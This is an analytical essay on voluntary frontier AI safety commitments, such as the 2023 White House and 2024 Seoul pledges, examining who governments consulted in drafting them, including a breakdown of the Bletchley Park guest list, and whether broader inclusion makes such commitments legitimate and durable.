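# Who is consulted on AI safety, and whether it makes companies' voluntary commitments legitimate and lasting

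## Voluntary AI safety commitments and how governments consult on them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government or the public without being legally required to. Since 2023, governments have relied heavily on such promises in their policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models have promised, among other things, to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and stop work on a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. Academics, rights groups, trade unions and other outsiders have often had little part in the meetings that produced these promises, and people disagree about how much that matters.

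Normally, no one can penalize or sue a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A contract requires agreement, but each side gives something in exchange and either can sue over a breach.

Codes of practice are easy to confuse with voluntary commitments because companies can usually choose whether to sign them, but a code can be tied to a binding law. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, although signing is not conclusive proof. A company that abandons the code must still obey the Act, whereas a company that abandons a voluntary commitment may not be bound by any other rules.

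### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024 and brought the total to sixteen, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

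The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. attack their own models in search of faults ("red-teaming"), with help from outside experts, and look for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for an ability to self-replicate, and for bias;
2. share information with governments and one another about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
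3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of telling users which sound and images come from AI;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
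8. build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support the training of students and workers.

Some of these promises are much more specific than others. Anyone can check whether a company runs a reward scheme for reported faults. It is harder to know what would count as breaking the seventh promise, under which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To judge companies' conduct, Wang and Huang's team had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average company met 53% of the indicators, based on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies also said they would engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate", which lets them decide when to do so.

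Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, for which the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples. They therefore did not cover models already on sale. The administration changed this clause for the second group of companies. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compares a model with the most advanced one the signing company itself has produced. The likely reason is that a firm such as Adobe might never train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed it to very little.

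The companies said they intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

The text contains no penalty for a company that breaks one of these promises, and the administration set up no body to monitor the signatories. Consumer law might still allow enforcement. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. The firm argued that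 a company that announces a safety practice and then neglects it may have misled its customers, even though the announcement was voluntary.

US authorities have since begun to use consumer law against AI companies. At the end of September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and other documents (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI in separate cases, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT is (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The states have not yet proved those allegations, and the journalists covering these cases do not connect them to the 2023 commitments.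 It is still unclear whether a court would punish a company for breaking a promise it made at the White House.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second founding text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024 to follow the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. All seven companies from the first White House round signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, the French company Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, according to MLex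 (2025), a regulatory news service.

The Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of the practices on the White House list and added a conditional promise to stop. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived online in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, sets out how this should work. A company assesses a model's risks over its whole life, including before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains which safeguards will keep the model below those thresholds, and what it will do if the model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the model below them, the company undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

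Each company sets its own thresholds. It should do so with "input from trusted actors", but the only ones the text names are home governments, and only "as appropriate". Civil society, academics and the public first appear in the eighth and last paragraph, under which a company must explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. Read literally, this paragraph allows a company to involve nobody as long as it says so. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

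The Seoul text sets no penalty for a breach either. Signatories were due to publish their frameworks by February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of published frameworks, and in a December 2025 copy of that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of other kinds. The visible consequence of missing the deadline was being named on METR's list. Even in published frameworks, many of the commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve.

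Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to government testers before release, but by late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

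### Why governments ask, and why companies agree

Speed is the most obvious reason for a government to prefer a voluntary commitment to a law. A company can start keeping a commitment the day it makes it, while a bill has to be drafted and passed, and usually takes effect only after a delay. President Biden openly treated the commitments as a stopgap. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called them a promising step and asked for new laws, regulations and oversight.

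Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the White House turned to voluntary commitments because a divided Congress had blocked legislation. Michael Depp (2023), a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, said that going beyond non-binding steps would take both an act of Congress and international agreement. Legislation was even harder to achieve at the Seoul summit, because no single legislature governs companies from California, Beijing and Abu Dhabi, but the two host governments could get all of them to sign the same commitments.

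The third reason is that nobody quite knew what to legislate. The White House drafters admitted that testing models was an open area of scientific inquiry, and a law that fixed a test method in 2023 might have been out of date before it took effect. Under a voluntary arrangement, companies can try different methods and see which work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, though their findings are mostly critical.

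None of this persuaded Bender, who thought a government should regulate in the public interest and not compromise with the companies it oversees. She also suggested that the vague wording may be the most the companies would accept. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul text but told the UK government that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

Companies sign voluntary commitments for several reasons. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that they want to help write "the test by which they will be graded". Too much influence of this kind results in regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules or the officials who oversee it toward its own interests. Companies also want public trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need for public confidence when he and five other executives signed a further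 voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Large companies also prefer to face similar expectations in different countries, and at the Seoul summit Meta's Nick Clegg said he looked forward to the "continued streamlining of international initiatives".

Companies can also sign without taking on much new work. OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the Seoul commitments with a safety framework that her company had adopted the year before, so much of OpenAI's work was already under way. Wang and colleagues warn that a company could even get credit for significant action while changing nothing.

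### Whom a government can consult

In a consultation, a government asks others for their views before it decides or agrees to something. Stakeholders are people or groups who can affect the decision or are affected by it. For frontier AI that is nearly everyone, so a government has to choose whom to consult. Many of the candidates belong to civil society organisations, which are non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, consumer groups and trade unions.

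Academics know what a given test can and cannot show. They can tell officials when a promise depends on a method that does not yet exist, and those with no industry funding have little to lose by doing so. Independent evaluators such as METR have more practical knowledge because they run the tests. If a company proposes to stop when its model reaches some dangerous ability, an evaluator can say whether anyone could measure that ability in time, and what access to the model that would require.

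Rights and consumer groups hear from people who believe that an automated system refused them a loan or that a chatbot hurt their child, so these groups can point to harms that a laboratory test would miss. Many also know how to bring a complaint to a regulator or a court, which may be useful when a company breaks its commitments. Trade unions have similar knowledge of workplaces, and their members can bargain over how an employer uses AI. The 2023 text reflects little of the unions' concerns and mentions workers only in the eighth promise, as people to train.

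AI safety non-profits concentrate on the most severe risks. Their staff can spend months comparing companies' frameworks, which few officials have time to do, and can propose their own thresholds. Critics say that not everyone shares these groups' priorities. Bender, for example, saw the attention to models that copy themselves as a sign of hype rather than "grounded thinking about actual risks".

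Ordinary citizens could help judge which risks are "intolerable", the central term in the Seoul commitments, even if it is less obvious what they could add on red-teaming and model weights. Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority on whether the people it would harm should accept that chance, or in return for what. A government can put such questions to a panel of citizens chosen by lot or survey a larger sample.

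The White House did meet several of these groups in 2023. Biden met researchers in June, and Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. These meetings were separate from the one with chief executives in May. The White House's list of those it had consulted "in developing these commitments" included only foreign governments, twenty in all.

### The claim in three steps

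Would it have made any difference to the commitments if more of these people had taken part? One argument that it would runs as follows:

1. Wider inclusion makes a commitment more legitimate.
2. Greater legitimacy makes it more costly for a company to break the commitment.
3. That cost makes the commitment last.

Inclusion here means who takes part in a consultation and how much they influence its result, so high attendance alone is not enough. A commitment has normative legitimacy if there are good reasons to accept it, and perceived legitimacy if people do accept it as rightful. For legitimacy to make a commitment last, it has to be the perceived kind. Even if a commitment deserves acceptance, a company will lose little by dropping it if customers, staff, investors and officials have never heard of it.

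A commitment is durable, or lasting, if it stays in force and undiluted when governments, markets or company plans change. Compliance means doing what the commitment says, and a durable commitment doesn't guarantee it. Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of administration, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the voluntary White House commitments. They remained in place on paper, though many of the companies had still published no evidence of keeping large parts of them.

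The argument needs all three steps to hold, and each can fail. People who took part in a consultation may come away angrier if they find that the companies had already settled the text. The public may regard a promise as legitimate and still not notice when a company breaks it. Abandoning a commitment may damage a company's reputation, but the company may judge that falling behind a competitor would be worse.

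## Who has been invited to government AI safety meetings

In 2023 the White House met AI companies and their critics separately, the US Senate met them together, and the British government did some of each at Bletchley Park. Enough official lists exist to work out who attended which meetings. But attendance is only part of inclusion, and how well each group was represented on the lists depends a good deal on how one classifies the guests.

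### Separate meetings at the White House

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris and nine other officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) list of the fourteen participants includes no academics and no leaders of rights groups or unions. The officials and executives discussed how open companies should be about their systems and how to evaluate and secure them. The July commitments, made eleven weeks later, covered all three subjects with promises to publish reports, test models and protect model weights. The May agenda was already close to the final text, though that doesn't prove that anyone negotiated wording at the meeting.

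Officials described the meeting as part of a wider effort to hear from researchers, advocates and civil rights organisations. They also met civil society leaders in San Francisco in June and held a listening session with union leaders on 30 June. The White House (2023) said the guests at that session included Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT, Sara Steffens of the Communications Workers of America, and Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

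On 12 July Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. She rejected the "false choice" between advancing innovation and protecting the public, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting* (2023). CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reports that the guests raised risks including fraud and deepfakes. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, began her remarks by saying she knew time was short (CDT, 2023).

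Outsiders spoke to the vice president nine days before the administration announced the commitments, but they couldn't question the companies in these meetings. A union leader who doubted one of Altman's assurances could only tell an official and hope that the official would pass the concern on.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted nine private AI Insight Forums with three other senators between September and December 2023. The senators were preparing for legislation, and nobody proposed any voluntary commitments at the first forum, according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press. The forums are still relevant because their guest lists are public and they show what happens when a government invites both companies and their critics.

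VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported that Schumer wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another while senators and their staff listened. The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests, around 60% of them well-known figures from technology companies. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the companies would be able to lobby Congress with nobody there to push back. Her complaint was a little too strong, since Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was also a guest, but the companies did have most of the seats.

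The later forums were more balanced. After six forums, Miller had counted 108 guests, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Her civil society category includes unions and civil rights groups, but also think tanks such as the conservative Heritage Foundation, so not everyone in it necessarily wanted tougher rules.

Unions had 13 of the first 127 places. The last two forums added Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's institute and Matthew Biggs, the president of an engineers' union, which makes about 15 of 165, or 9%. (The total of 165, which Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, also gives, really counts seats. Ballantyne and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt each came twice.)

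The mix of guests changed a lot with the topic. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from unions. The national security forum had 21 guests, but only one came from a union and two from civil liberties groups. Miller thought it was perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums.

The forum on "doomsday scenarios" was the closest in subject to the voluntary commitments. By the affiliations Miller lists, seven of its 17 guests worked for companies or investors, five for universities, four for non-profits and one for the AFL-CIO's institute. Schumer asked everyone for their probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Russell was not a neutral observer, since he had signed a public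 call that March to pause the training of the most powerful models. But if he was right, the choice of guests largely determined which estimates the senators heard.

Being invited did not guarantee much time to speak, either. Sixteen people shared two hours at the forum on "high impact" uses of AI. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, had more to say about discrimination in banking but never got a second turn. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time. Guests, including those who had not managed to speak, could also send the senators written statements.

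The forums were closed to the press and the public, which drew a lot of criticism. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, defended the closed format to Lazzaro. He said that no senator was performing for television because there were no cameras, and that he saw around 80 congressional staff taking notes. He may well be right that the discussion was better, but people who weren't there couldn't check.

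### The dispute over Bletchley Park

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In early October, Matt Clifford, the technology investor whom Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had chosen to help organise it, announced that about 100 people would attend. They would be ministers, heads of leading AI companies, academics and civil society representatives, in roughly equal numbers. Clifford said attendance was limited because the venue is small and he wanted a tightly focused discussion (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023).

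He also said that the only companies there would be those building the most powerful models. Some people suspected that this would help big firms shut out competitors. Tech Monitor reported that Clifford told them the aim was instead to put more scrutiny on companies with potentially dangerous systems and leave companies doing narrower work free to get on with it.

Tech Monitor found two critics with different objections. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a group that writes AI standards, thought that governments and large companies could not know all the harms AI causes unless they heard from the people it harms. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, wanted start-ups at the meetings because later rules would apply to them too. A government could accept Carrier's argument about identifying risks without accepting Almasque's about fairness between competitors, or vice versa.

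The main protest came on 30 October, when more than 100 signatories sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Cantwell-Corn published the letter's main passages for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

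The signatories wrote that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI and had involved civil society only selectively. They also objected that the summit would concentrate on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address harms that people already suffer, such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and argued that solving these would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They asked to take part as equals in the summit and the work after it.

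The letter's signatories included the International Trade Union Confederation, whose member unions have 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The European Trade Union Confederation and the AFL-CIO also signed. A federation's signature may not reflect its members' views. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023), the group's Abby Burke accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set its agenda.

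Some of the letter's signatories were individuals, such as the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla also signed, although AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation were on the guest list. It therefore isn't quite right to call it a letter from over 100 excluded organisations, as people sometimes do. The signatories could not have checked the official guest list before signing, because the UK government published it only on 31 October, according to the update log of its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023).

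The UK government defended its consultation in a companion page to the guest list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Since space at the summit was limited, it had arranged 24 other events, some with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Ministers went to most of these, and hundreds of people and organisations took part. According to officials' summary, participants broadly agreed that the frontier risks on the agenda were real. They also raised bias, disinformation and job losses, and some warned that complicated rules would favour the technology giants.

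Outsiders could therefore give the government their views without going to Bletchley. But the summary doesn't list who attended or attribute views to anyone, so a reader can't tell whether the worry about jobs came from one union official or fifty employers. Officials also published it the day before the summit began, which left other participants little time to use it.

On the first day of the summit, twelve invited civil society organisations and experts signed a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They included the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Marietje Schaake of Stanford. They called for enforceable rules in place of voluntary measures, legally required independent testing, and research free of industry influence. They also wrote that the government had invited only "a small subset" of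 the groups that work on AI, so their views could not stand in for those of everyone AI affects. They wanted future talks to include more people from outside the rich countries.

I would give this statement more weight than the letter on whether the guest list was too short, because these twelve had nothing to gain for themselves by saying it was, while people who had been left out had an obvious reason to complain.

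A week later Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, defended the summit to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe. He cited the guest list as proof that both had come, and it does include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League as well as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Clifford added that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

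Clifford also stressed the need for speed, since he had joined the department only ten weeks before and companies were about to release much more powerful models in 2024. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, similarly argued in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* that the alternative to this summit was nothing at all, rather than a better summit.

Speed and a small venue are decent reasons for a short guest list, but they don't explain who was on it. The organisers applied their rule about companies flexibly. The final list had 40 industry bodies, including Sony and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, neither of which is a frontier AI developer. About 150 people attended, and if there was space for companies like these, the organisers could have included the TUC.

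The second day matters more for voluntary commitments. Clifford told the MPs that it had a separate invitation list, which included nine developers: the seven companies from the first White House round, Mistral, and one of Elon Musk's companies. He said all nine agreed to let governments test their next models before release, though the Politico report on missed testing concerned only four. The other parties to the agreement were the G7 countries and a few like-minded governments. Clifford admitted that the agreement bound nobody and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". Civil society groups attended the summit, but none was a party to this agreement, the only promise that companies made there.

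### One guest list, counted twice

The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), groups the guests under the government's own categories. Besides the host, it includes 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 industry bodies and 46 bodies under "academia and civil society". Academia and civil society make up 53% of the 86 entries that are not governments or multilateral organisations.

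But some of the 46 have close ties to industry. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, which is listed separately among the companies. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi builds its own models with state money, and six months later it signed the Seoul commitments alongside the companies. Counting these three as industry leaves 43 out of 86, or half.

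A stricter test would also count institutes that merely accept company grants as industry. Each one reclassified takes about 1.2 percentage points off the share, so getting it below 40% would mean moving twelve of the original 46. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, a philanthropic organisation, are both counted as industry, and correcting that would raise the share. The government also filed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency under academia and civil society, though it is a public research funder whose chair at the time was Clifford.

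So the first day was roughly balanced on any reasonable count of organisations, though the list doesn't give the number of people each one sent. Including governments would give a more flattering figure, with two thirds of the guests from outside industry, while counting only the parties to the second day's testing agreement would give a worse one, because they included no universities or civil society groups.

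### After Bletchley

The United States set up two standing bodies in 2024 that in principle gave outsiders an ongoing role. In February the Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to help its new AI Safety Institute with technical work such as testing guidelines. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

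The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Thirteen of its 22 members ran companies, including all four executives who had gone to the White House in May 2023. Five members came from civil society (counting a think tank scholar), three from government and one from a university. None came from a union. The board lasted about nine months, until the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

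On 14 May 2024, before the Seoul summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met more than 50 business representatives. techUK (2024), which hosted the event, described it as a way to bring in different voices, but all the representatives came from its own member companies. Donelan may have met other groups elsewhere.

Later summits reached many more governments. Bletchley had 28 countries, including Britain, while the Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with India, drew participants from more than 100. New Delhi hosted the next summit in 2026. Inviting more governments does not necessarily bring in more civil society groups from their countries. At Bletchley, civil society groups came from fewer countries than the governments did.

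### Who keeps coming, and who is missing

The table puts the counts side by side. A dash marks a missing count, and "outsiders" means everyone except governments and companies.

| Date | Convenor and meeting | Participants | Companies | Universities | Civil society | Unions | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | White House, chief executives | 14, including 10 officials | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing (none present) |
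| 30 June 2023 | White House, union leaders | – | – | – | – | At least 3 | Speak |
| 12 July 2023 | Vice President Harris, consumer, labour and rights groups | – | – | – | – | – | Speak |
| Sept–Nov 2023 | US Senate, first six forums | 108 | 44 | 14 | Nearly 40, including unions | – | Speak, send written statements |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | UK government, Bletchley Park | 120 organisations besides the host | 40 | 17 | 29 | 0 | Attend and speak on the first day |
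| 6 Dec 2023 | US Senate, "doomsday" forum | 17 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Speak, send written statements |
| Feb 2024 | US Commerce Department, consortium | Over 200 organisations | – | – | – | – | Contribute to technical work |
| Apr 2024 | US Homeland Security, advisory board | 22, including 3 officials | 13 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Advise |
| 14 May 2024 | UK technology secretary at techUK | Over 50 | Over 50 | – | – | – | – |

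The count of 29 civil society bodies at Bletchley covers everything in the government's category except universities and their departments, so it includes academies, funders and a few public agencies. Outsiders neither signed nor drafted a commitment at any of these meetings, but the EU later let them comment on successive drafts of its code of practice.

The same few organisations have been invited repeatedly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft attended meetings at the White House, the Senate and Bletchley, and were represented on the Homeland Security board. Among the non-profits, CDT comes closest to this record. It attended Harris's meeting, two Senate forums and Bletchley, and its president sat on the board. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has a similar record. Such groups employ specialists and have offices near the officials who send the invitations, so a government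 in a hurry would understandably call them first.

American officials held a separate meeting for unions and gave them about a tenth of the seats at the Senate's meetings, while the British government's list of 120 organisations included no unions. Many unions signed the letter, so the British government had candidates it could have invited.

Few groups from poorer countries attended, even when their governments did. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all sent delegations to Bletchley, but only four of the 46 academic and civil society bodies came from outside high-income countries: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the National University of Cordoba in Argentina, and two Chinese organisations. A Kenyan official may represent the country's general interests, but is less likely to represent the Kenyans who label data for American companies, particularly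 if the government hopes to attract more of that work.

Small developers were slightly better represented than Almasque had feared. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry bodies and classed 16 of them as start-ups or scale-ups. These tended to be older and larger ones, such as Faculty AI, founded in 2014. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The only small newcomer Clifford mentioned on the second day was Mistral. He had wanted it there to represent open-source models, and it had raised a lot of capital by then.

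## Who has a claim to take part, and who can speak for others

People whom a government leaves out of a meeting on AI safety can object that AI affects them or that they have expertise the meeting needs. The unions that protested about Bletchley Park said that AI was already affecting workers. An evaluator such as METR could argue that it knows how to test models and that the meeting's text will be worse without its help. These arguments favour different people, since a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets may know nothing about model testing, and an expert on testing may have no more at stake than anyone else.

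### The people a decision affects

Roman law had a maxim that all must approve what touches all. Political theorists now call this idea the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state it as a rule that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. For the release of a frontier model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it.
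2. The release of a frontier model can affect people in every country.
3. So people in every country should be able to influence the release, including any promises a company makes about it.

The second premise is hard to dispute. A fraudster in one country can use an online model against victims in another, and borders would not contain a pathogen designed with a model's help. Most of the people at risk live far from the developers. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

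Fung and Gray begin with a similar case from a novel by Neal Stephenson. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which makes the weather milder in some countries and worse in others. The state government doesn't care and the federal government doesn't notice, so people harmed in other countries have no democratic way to influence him, and one country sends soldiers.

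The first premise needs more defence. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that a democracy cannot vote on who may vote, because it would first have to know who may take part in that vote. Most countries settle the matter by nationality, which usually rests on a shared territory or history. Goodin argued that this makes sense only because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. But if interests justify the boundary, people abroad whose interests are at stake should have a say too.

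Goodin then pointed out that nobody can list the people a decision actually affects before knowing what the decision is. Whether a translator in Manila loses her job to a new model, for instance, may depend on whether the company releases it, at what price and with what limits. Under the principle, everyone whom any of the options might affect must therefore have a say. Since almost anything could go on the agenda, that means nearly everyone in the world must have a say on nearly everything. Goodin accepted that this was impossible and suggested that outsiders could instead be compensated under international law for the effects of other countries' decisions.

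Some theorists prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say in making a rule only to people who have to obey it. In one of Goodin's examples, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Foreign fishermen therefore have a claim under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle.

The narrower rule gives odd results for frontier AI. A model release commands nobody, so it gives the public no claim to take part. A voluntary commitment applies only to the companies that sign it, so they would have the best claim, while the people they might harm would have none. A law on releases would also give foreign developers a claim if it applied to them. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* points out that states already have some laws that bind foreigners abroad, such as those against terrorism and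 counterfeiting.

In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) argues that the all-subjected principle is neat but increasingly irrelevant, because even powerful states no longer control everything that shapes their citizens' lives. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the broader all-affected principle. The broader principle is clearly the better fit, at least for frontier AI, but it needs limits.

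Being affected by a choice does not always give someone a right to a say in it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, several people want to marry the same woman. Her choice may affect all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote. A start-up that loses customers to a better model is in much the same position. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects more generally that people who use this principle to argue for global democracy haven't properly specified what is wrong with being affected.

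Warren would count only effects on people's ability to develop and govern their own lives, and would give a stronger claim to those with more at stake. The suitors have no claim, because giving them a vote would take away the woman's control over her own life. The start-up's lost sales count for little on this test, while a serious risk of dying in an epidemic counts for a great deal.

How much more say people with a larger stake should have is an open question. Angell and Huseby discuss several options in *The All Affected Principle*, including giving each person more weight on a decision the more it affects her, and giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. But Thomas Christiano, a contributor to Fung and Gray's book, observes that in real bargaining the people with most at stake usually have the worst alternatives and therefore the least power.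 A data labeller who needs next week's pay, for example, is in a poor position to bargain with an AI company.

Anna Stilz, another contributor, doubts that having a say protects people very well. Minorities can be right about their interests and still be outvoted, so firm rights may do more for them than taking part in the decision. She also thinks that universities, churches and companies can legitimately govern themselves without being democracies. That is a good reason to let a laboratory choose its own research topics, but a much weaker one when a mistake could kill people who have no connection to the laboratory.

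Having a say can mean much less than having a vote. Fung and Gray also count speaking at a hearing, bargaining through a union, and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. For a frontier release, it seems reasonable that the company owes everyone a public review of this kind, and owes the groups with the most at stake a chance to respond to it. The Seoul commitments don't require that much, and the protesters at Bletchley wanted more.

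*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle can also exclude people. Someone with nothing at stake has no claim to take part under it, so the case for inviting her has to rest on what she knows.

### The people who know something useful

The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on fairness. It has three premises:

1. The developers and officials who write safety commitments have similar training and information, so they tend to miss the same problems.
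2. People with different experience will notice some of those problems.
3. The drafters can recognise a good correction and are willing to adopt it.

If all three are true, a commitment will be better when outsiders help with it.

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave the second premise a mathematical form in 2004. In their model, each possible solution has a value, and one solution is the best. Each problem solver starts from some solution and improves it until she gets stuck. In a team, when one member gets stuck, the next continues from the same solution, and the team stops when nobody can improve it. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a team drawn at random will do better than an equally large team of the best individual problem solvers.

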